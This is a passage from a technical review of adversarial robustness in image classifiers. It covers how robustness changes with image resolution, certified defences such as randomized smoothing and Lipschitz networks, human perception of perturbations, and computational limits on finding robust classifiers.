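Three of the four network designs were convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50). The fourth combined a small trainable classifier with the fixed image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web. Each design had four versions: an ordinary one, one with adversarial training, and two that cleaned the image before classifying it, either by JPEG compression or with a denoising network. Across three datasets and four resolutions, this made 192 networks.

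The attack changed an image in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's error, and stopped as soon as the network gave a wrong label. A network's robustness was measured by the mean squared error m, between the original and altered images, that was enough to fool it on 90% of the test images it had classified correctly. The table shows m for the most robust of the 16 networks at each resolution, with the corresponding Euclidean length ε = √(nm) (own calculation).

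| Dataset | Measure | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | m | 0.00067 | 0.00010 | 0.000074 | 0.000043 |
| | ε | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | m | 0.00032 | 0.00015 | 0.000087 | 0.000057 |
| | ε | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | m | 0.000071 | 0.000038 | 0.0000065 | 0.0000031 |
| | ε | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

From the lowest to the highest resolution, the mean squared error fell about 6-fold for Food-30, 15-fold for VegSeed and more than 20-fold for ResynthDB. On Food-30, the error fell with every increase in resolution for all 16 combinations of design and defence. Adversarial training gave the most robust network in every case except ResynthDB at 400 × 400, where CLIP with JPEG compression did best.

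Part of the VegSeed decline comes from comparing different architectures. An adversarially trained EfficientNet was unusually robust at 64 × 64, but ResNet-50 was the most robust at higher resolutions. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone, the mean squared error fell by a factor of 5.6, about the same as on Food-30.

Some of the perturbations are extremely small. On the usual scale of 256 levels, m corresponds to less than half a level per value for the most robust ResynthDB network at 400 × 400, and to about 0.06 levels for an ordinary ResNet-50 (own calculation). Saving the image at 256 levels would erase such changes if they were spread evenly over it, so the attack may have to be somewhat larger to work on a stored image.

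### Smaller per value, larger in total

Whether higher resolution makes attacks easier depends on the measure. For Food-30, the change per value shrinks from about 4.5 levels at 64 × 64 to 1.9 at 400 × 400, but the total Euclidean length grows from 2.0 to 5.2. The number of values rises 39-fold, so a constant change per value would have increased the length 6.25-fold, but it increased only 2.7-fold. For ResynthDB, the length hardly changed.

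Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue for holding the change per value fixed when comparing images of different sizes. This preserves the ratio of the image's length to the perturbation's, and they suggest it could match a constant threshold of human perception.

The distance between classes is another reason to prefer the mean squared error (own calculation). By the averaging argument for enlarged digits, if the block averages of two large pictures are a distance D apart, the large pictures themselves are at least bD apart. The distance between classes therefore grows at least as fast as √n when the small pictures are block averages of the large ones. On Food-30, the attack becomes 2.7 times as long while the distance between classes becomes about 6 times as large, so the attack covers a smaller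 share of that distance, and in this sense the networks did become more vulnerable.

### Targeted attacks

An attacker may also want a specific wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to this case. If U stays bounded and each decision region fills at least a fraction V₀ of the cube, an attacker can reach any chosen region by making the perturbation about √(ln(1/V₀)/π) longer. This extra length does not depend on n, so its effect on mean squared error becomes negligible as n grows. But the theorem assumes a bounded density, which the measured volumes contradict.

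In the experiments, targeted attacks on Food-30 needed 3.6 times the mean squared error of untargeted ones at 64 × 64 and 2.6 times at 400 × 400, averaged over target classes. This fall in the ratio is poor evidence of concentration of measure, although it resembles the predicted effect, because the extra length rose from 1.7 to 3.2, while the theorem's formula gives a constant 1.04 for 30 regions of equal volume (own calculation).

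### Networks as the source of the vulnerability

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the vulnerability comes from high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks. Several results show that networks alone can produce it.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the greater vulnerability at higher resolution to the networks, and write that higher resolution should help a classifier rather than hurt it. Their basic argument considers one artificial neuron that sums n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Before training, programmers usually choose random weights of typical size 1/√n, so that the sum stays in the same range whatever the number of inputs. An attacker who shifts every input by a small amount t, always in the harmful direction, changes the sum by about n · t/√n = t√n. The same shift per input therefore does more damage in a larger image. They proved that untrained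 networks of most common designs behave this way. In their experiments the effect persisted after training, though regularization that penalizes sensitivity to small changes weakened it and, when strong enough, removed it.

By this argument, the mean squared error needed to fool a network falls as 1/n, or 39-fold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400. Concentration of measure predicts the same decline for classes spread evenly over the cube, because the required ε then stays constant (own calculation). We therefore could not use the scaling with n to distinguish the two explanations, even if the experiments had matched it exactly. The error needed to fool the most robust networks fell less than 39-fold, while for the ordinary ResNet-50 on ResynthDB it fell about 130-fold.

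Networks have a further weakness when images lie near a low-dimensional surface. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) studies two-layer networks trained on clusters of points with d meaningful dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. Part of each neuron's weights points away from the surface that contains the data. During ordinary training this part acts like a constant, so the network still classifies new points from the same clusters correctly, but an attacker can use it to change the output by moving a point off the surface. The paper proves that the required perturbation shrinks as the gap D − d grows, and it gives needlessly high image resolution as an example of such a gap. In the paper's model, the distances between points stay the same as D grows, while resizing images multiplies the distances between them by about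 √n. For images, the result therefore means that the mean squared error of the required perturbation falls, though ε may not.

The number of inputs to the network is not the only factor. CLIP resizes every picture to 224 × 224, so its encoder receives the same number of values whether the original is 64 × 64 or 128 × 128 pixels. The mean squared error needed to fool the ordinary CLIP network on Food-30 still halved at the higher resolution. This is probably because enlarging a 64 × 64 picture smooths any change made to it, while at 128 × 128 the attacker can add finer patterns, to which the encoder is sensitive.

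In earlier experiments, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) resized images from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and trained similar networks at each size. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but it was also worse for very small images under every attack except one.

### Why attacks do not settle whether a robust classifier exists

An attack on a network can show that this network has adversarial examples, but it can't rule out a robust classifier that current training methods never find. The 192 networks vary in design and defence, but all learned by gradient descent, which changes the weights step by step to reduce the error on the training images.

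Gradient descent can miss robust solutions even when they exist. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) studies two-layer networks and data points that are almost at right angles. In n dimensions, some of these networks classify all the points correctly and withstand perturbations of length on the order of √n. But if gradient descent with very small steps brings the training error to zero, from any starting weights, it approaches a network that a much smaller perturbation can fool on every point. The data are well separated, so the vulnerability comes entirely from training.

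The averaging argument of Shafahi and colleagues goes further on the decline with resolution. It works for photographs as well as enlarged digits, as long as the small pictures are block averages of the large ones (own calculation, like the rest of this subsection). Suppose a classifier for 64 × 64 pictures is (ε, δ)-robust. A second classifier that averages each 4 × 4 block of a 256 × 256 picture and passes the result to the first is (4ε, δ)-robust. Both have the same failure rate at the same mean squared error. The lowest possible failure rate at a given m therefore cannot rise from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256, so the data cannot be responsible for the decline measured with the attacks between these sizes.

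The averaging step, applied to the networks in the table, would keep the mean squared error for 90% success as high at 256 × 256 as at 64 × 64. That is nearly 4 times the measured value for Food-30, 9 times for VegSeed and 11 times for ResynthDB. These figures are approximate because the researchers shrank their pictures by bilinear interpolation, not exact block averaging. The drawback is that the low-resolution networks usually classified fewer unaltered images correctly.

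The argument only compares resolutions, so it does not show how robust a classifier can be at 64 × 64. The attacks cannot show this either. They give only an upper bound on each tested network's robustness, because the search may have missed a smaller perturbation, and this bound does not apply to classifiers that nobody has trained.

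## Certified classifiers as evidence that classes are separated

A certificate can show that a network is robust, which attacks cannot, because it proves that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a certain distance of a given one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier can still be confidently wrong throughout a whole neighbourhood. Certified accuracy at size ε therefore counts only the images that a classifier labels correctly and whose certificate reaches at least ε.

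### What a certified accuracy establishes

Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 1 − δ at size ε on held-out images. As in the earlier construction, let S_k be the set of images that provably keep the label k under attack. The sets for different classes are more than 2ε apart. Averaged over the classes, a fraction δ of the images falls outside the set for their own class, so at most a fraction δ lies too close to another class. This is strong localization, up to sampling error. With 10,000 test images, the true certified accuracy is at most 1.2 percentage points below the measured one, at 95% confidence (own calculation).

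How much this establishes depends on δ. A certified accuracy of 60% leaves open whether the other 40% of images have close neighbours in other classes. It is still far higher than that of a classifier that always gives the same answer, which is perfectly stable but has a certified accuracy of only 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. A low certified accuracy is not evidence that the classes touch, because the classifier may be poor or the proof may underestimate its stability.

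### Two kinds of certificate

Exact verification of an ordinary network is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues explain, so researchers build classifiers that are easy to certify. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing are currently the two leading kinds for Euclidean attacks.

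A Lipschitz network gives each class a score, and a change of length r in the image moves the vector of scores by at most L·r, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The gap between any two scores then changes by at most √2·L·r, so the predicted class stays the same if r is smaller than the top score's lead over the second-highest score divided by √2·L. This bound on r is the certified radius. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.2, it is about 0.14, or 36/255, a standard perturbation size in this field.

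The value of L for a whole network is at most the product of the values for its layers. In ordinary networks this product is usually so large that the certificates are useless. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore uses only operations that never enlarge a change in their input, such as rotations, shifts of the picture and absolute values.

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the picture, repeats this many times, and returns the label that wins the most votes. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If an attacker moves the picture by r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r as well. Of all the regions that hold a share p of the cloud, a half-space can lose the most, and its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The winning label keeps its majority as long as this exceeds ½,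 so the certified radius is

σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, if σ = 0.5 and 97.7% of noisy copies get the winning label, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.0 and the radius is 1.0.

In practice, p must be estimated from a sample of noisy copies. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 copies per image and accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even a unanimous vote then proves only that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ (own calculation). False certificates add at most 0.1 percentage points to the certified accuracy on average. The classifier defined by the exact vote exists even though nobody can compute that vote, and strong localization requires only that it exists.

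### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table shows some of the highest certified accuracies that papers from 2025 and 2026 report or list. The Lipschitz result comes from Hu and colleagues, and the result at ε = 0.75 comes from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026). Sun and colleagues measured the ImageNet results for one-step denoising, an earlier method that cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. The other figures come from a comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026). They include results for DensePure, a 2022 method that denoises each copy repeatedly and takes a vote. The conversions assume 224 × 224 pixels for ImageNet (own calculation).

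| Dataset | ε | m | Levels per value | Certified accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.0000065 | 0.65 | 81.7% | Lipschitz network |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.000020 | 1.2 | 81.0% | smoothing |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.000081 | 2.3 | 60.2% | smoothing, several networks |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.00018 | 3.5 | 44.3% | smoothing |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.00033 | 4.6 | 39.5% | smoothing, several networks |
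| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.0000017 | 0.33 | 64.4% | smoothing, one-step denoising |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.0000066 | 0.66 | 52.4% | smoothing, one-step denoising |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.0000066 | 0.66 | 67.0% | smoothing, DensePure |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 0.000027 | 1.3 | 42.2% | smoothing, DensePure |

On CIFAR-10, m = 0.0001 corresponds to ε = 0.55, so current classifiers provably withstand a change of 2.5 levels per value on roughly half of the test images. This is better evidence of separation than distances within a sample, because the classifier was not trained on these images. But the certified distances are much smaller. A certificate at ε = 0.5 means the sets are more than 1 unit apart, while a CIFAR-10 image is on average more than 8 units from the nearest image of another class.

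For ImageNet, the certificates cover much smaller changes per value. Reaching m = 0.0001 at 224 × 224 pixels would take a radius of 3.88, but the largest radius that can be certified with the strongest noise Sun and colleagues used, σ = 1, is 3.2 (own calculation). The results for the two datasets are more alike at equal mean squared error. An ε of 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and an ε of 1 on ImageNet both give an m of about 0.0000065. The best certified accuracies in the table at these radii are 82% and 67%, respectively, although ImageNet has 100 times as many classes.

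The ImageNet figures are also less precise. Sun and colleagues report only multiples of 0.2%, as they would if they had tested 500 images. With that sample size, the true certified accuracy could be 5.5 percentage points lower than reported (own calculation). Small samples are common because certification is slow. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that DensePure takes 36 minutes per image, so certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images one after another would take about three and a half years.

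Much of the shortfall comes from the classifiers, not the data. Hu and colleagues list a 2021 Lipschitz network that certified 61.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 0.14. A larger network of the same type, trained with extra computer-generated images, reached 77.7%, and their own network reached 81.7%. The test images were the same throughout, so class overlap cannot explain the failures that disappeared with better training. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of Hu and colleagues' network raised certified accuracy at ε = 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off.

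### Accuracy under attack

Most robust classifiers come without certificates, so researchers attack them and report how many images are still classified correctly. The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of strong attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that a classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be lower than its certified accuracy, because no attack succeeds on a provably robust image. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under AutoAttack.

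*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports 84.9% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5. This is about 25 percentage points above the certified figure in the table and 10 points below the network's accuracy on unaltered images. If the attacks found nearly every weakness, CIFAR-10 would be strongly localized at this ε with δ of about 0.15. That assumption is plausible but unproven, since stronger attacks have broken many earlier defences.

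Accuracy falls further below clean accuracy under attacks that limit the change to each value. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 74% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8 levels, while the best clean accuracy is close to 100%. The four robust ImageNet classifiers of Reznik and colleagues kept 42–62% accuracy under changes of up to 4 levels. If every value changed by the full 4 levels, m would be 0.00025, about 37 times the level at which DensePure certifies 67% (own calculation). The comparison is loose because a Euclidean attacker could concentrate a change of the same total length on a few values.

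Certification also lowers accuracy before any attack. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that the classifier used in one-step denoising correctly labels 88.6% of unaltered ImageNet pictures. With noise of σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy at radius 0 and 52.4% at ε = 1. The noise therefore accounts for 14 of the 36 percentage points lost at ε = 1.

### Classifiers built from localized sets

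Neither kind of certificate requires knowing where the classes lie, but in 2023 Pal and colleagues built a classifier that uses this structure directly. It assumes that each class lies near a low-dimensional linear subspace, a flat surface through the origin. To classify a picture, the classifier reconstructs it as a weighted sum of training images, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. It then takes a majority vote among the training images the reconstruction selects.

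The selection depends on which face of a certain polyhedron is closest to the picture, after rescaling. If a change to the picture leaves the closest face the same, the selected images and the label stay the same too. The certified region is therefore a polyhedron instead of a ball. It can extend far in some directions, so the classifier can withstand some changes much larger than any ball-shaped certificate would allow.

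On MNIST, with 10,000 training images and every image scaled to length 1, this classifier was about 97% accurate. The certified accuracy of a smoothed network fell below 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, at about ε = 0.06. Attacks restricted to the polyhedra reduced the smoothed network's actual accuracy to below 10% at around ε = 0.4 but did not affect the subspace classifier.

The comparison favours the subspace classifier, because the attacks stay inside regions it has already certified. The smoothed network also used very weak noise (σ = 0.02), for which even 10,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.064 (own calculation). The polyhedra are weak evidence of separation, because they may be thin in some directions, and computing the largest ball that fits inside one is impractical. Ordinary smoothing gives stronger evidence for MNIST. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing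 Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 96.9% at ε = 0.75, a change of about 7 levels per value. MNIST is therefore strongly localized at this ε, with δ of about 0.03.

The 2024 paper by Pal and colleagues covers attackers who can change a few pixels by any amount. Their classifier, Box-NN, represents each class by a set of boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The distance from a picture to a box is the number of pixels whose values fall outside the box, and the picture gets the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most 1, so it shrinks the difference between two distances by at most 2. If a picture has 3 pixels outside the nearest box and 31 outside the nearest box of any other class, the difference is 28, and changing fewer than 14 pixels cannot alter the label.

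Training starts with small boxes around randomly chosen training images, then adjusts their limits to increase the lead. The usual measure of success is the median certified radius, the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of the test images are still provably classified correctly. Box-NN reached 13 pixels on MNIST, where the best earlier method reached 12, and 22 on Fashion-MNIST, where the one earlier method tested reached 16. By the midpoint argument, at least half of the MNIST images lie in sets that differ from those of other classes in more than 26 of the 784 pixels (own calculation).

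Box-NN does worse than some of its rivals when the attacker can change only very few pixels. Pal and colleagues also found it hard to train on more complex images. Emmanouilidis and colleagues avoid having to find the sets among the pictures themselves by passing each picture through a pretrained encoder, a network that turns it into a shorter list of numbers. They then fit a normal distribution to each class in the encoder's output and label a new picture with the class whose distribution fits it best. The boundaries between normal distributions have simple formulas, so a lower limit on the distance to the nearest boundary is easy to compute.

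On CIFAR-10 they report 78.2% at ε = 0.5, well above the 60.2% in the table. I left this figure out of the table because it is not strictly proven. Converting a distance in the encoder's output into a distance between images requires the maximum factor by which the encoder can stretch a small change. They estimate this maximum by sampling, which can miss the worst case. With a proven limit, the result would be valid even if the classes are not normally distributed, because each certificate applies to an individual image and the share of images with a certificate is measured on held-out images.

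### Human vision as evidence

Pal and colleagues infer localization from robust human vision, but by the converse theorem, such robustness would imply strong localization. They add that people can be robust without being perfect, since someone may mistake a badly written 5 for a 6 even though small changes to a digit rarely affect what people see. In 2024 they extended the inference to attacks that change a few pixels, arguing that people still recognize any ImageNet photograph after such a change.

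Larger changes have affected people in experiments. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, created changes that fooled many networks at once and showed the altered pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. The changes, of up to 32 levels per value, influenced which class people chose. The result applies only to brief glimpses.

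Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a stronger effect in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Changes computed with ordinary networks hardly affected people, but changes of the same size computed with adversarially trained networks often made people see a different class. The changes had a Euclidean length of up to 30 on 224 × 224 pictures, or about 20 levels per value. Their mean squared error was up to 60 times the 0.0001 used as the main example here (own calculation). The experiment shows that people resist ordinary adversarial examples partly because of how attackers choose them, but it does not show that changes with an error of 0.0001 can fool people.

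Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best network. From a small test, they estimated that human accuracy under changes of up to 8 levels would plateau near 90%, because some altered pictures no longer show their original class. This weakens the case for human robustness to changes of that size, but it does not rule out a robust classifier, which only has to keep the original label, even when people can no longer recognize the picture.

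### When a robust classifier exists but is hard to find

Even if photographs are strongly localized, finding a robust classifier may be computationally hard. Pal and colleagues note that this would not conflict with their theorems. Finding such a classifier is a different problem from verifying a given network.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for a broad range of tasks, a robust classifier can be found from relatively few examples if one exists and computing time is unlimited. To see why, suppose the robust classifier is one of M known candidates (own calculation). With enough images, we can estimate every candidate's failure rate under attack to within 5 percentage points and choose the best. By Hoeffding's inequality, doubling M requires only about 140 more images. The earlier example of 10^1000 scattered points would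 still require too many images, because it has so many possible arrangements that even the logarithm of M exceeds 10^1000.

Testing every candidate takes far too long when M is large, and sometimes no shortcut exists. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task with two classes that a linear classifier can learn easily when there is no attacker. A classifier that withstands large changes also exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But no efficient statistical query algorithm can find a classifier that withstands even small changes. Such an algorithm uses only averages over the data, each with a small error, rather than individual examples. Training by gradient descent roughly fits this description, because each step uses an average over many images. The proof needs no unproven assumption, but it does not cover algorithms that use individual examples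 in other ways.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) covers all efficient algorithms, but only under the assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. In a simplified version of the argument, each picture contains a random message, written in black and white with an error-correcting code. A function of the message and a secret key determines the class. The function is chosen so that nobody without the key can efficiently predict the class of a new message better than guessing. One additional value in the picture is slightly brighter for one class than for the other.

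An ordinary classifier can avoid all mistakes by reading the additional value, but a tiny change to that value makes it fail. There is also a robust classifier that decodes the message and applies the key. In a picture with 12,288 values, a code that corrects errors in 5% of them would make this classifier robust up to ε = 12.4, more than ten times the perturbation size for m = 0.0001 (own calculation). An efficient learner that sees only labelled pictures cannot find this classifier or any other robust one that beats guessing. The paper also describes tasks for which robust classifiers exist but all take too long to run.

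Nobody has shown that photographs resemble these artificial tasks, in which the classes depend on information that is hidden by design. Degwekar and colleagues also prove that any task for which robust classifiers exist but are hard to learn in this sense could be used to build cryptographic tools. If classifying photographs were such a task, ordinary labelled photographs could be used to build them too.
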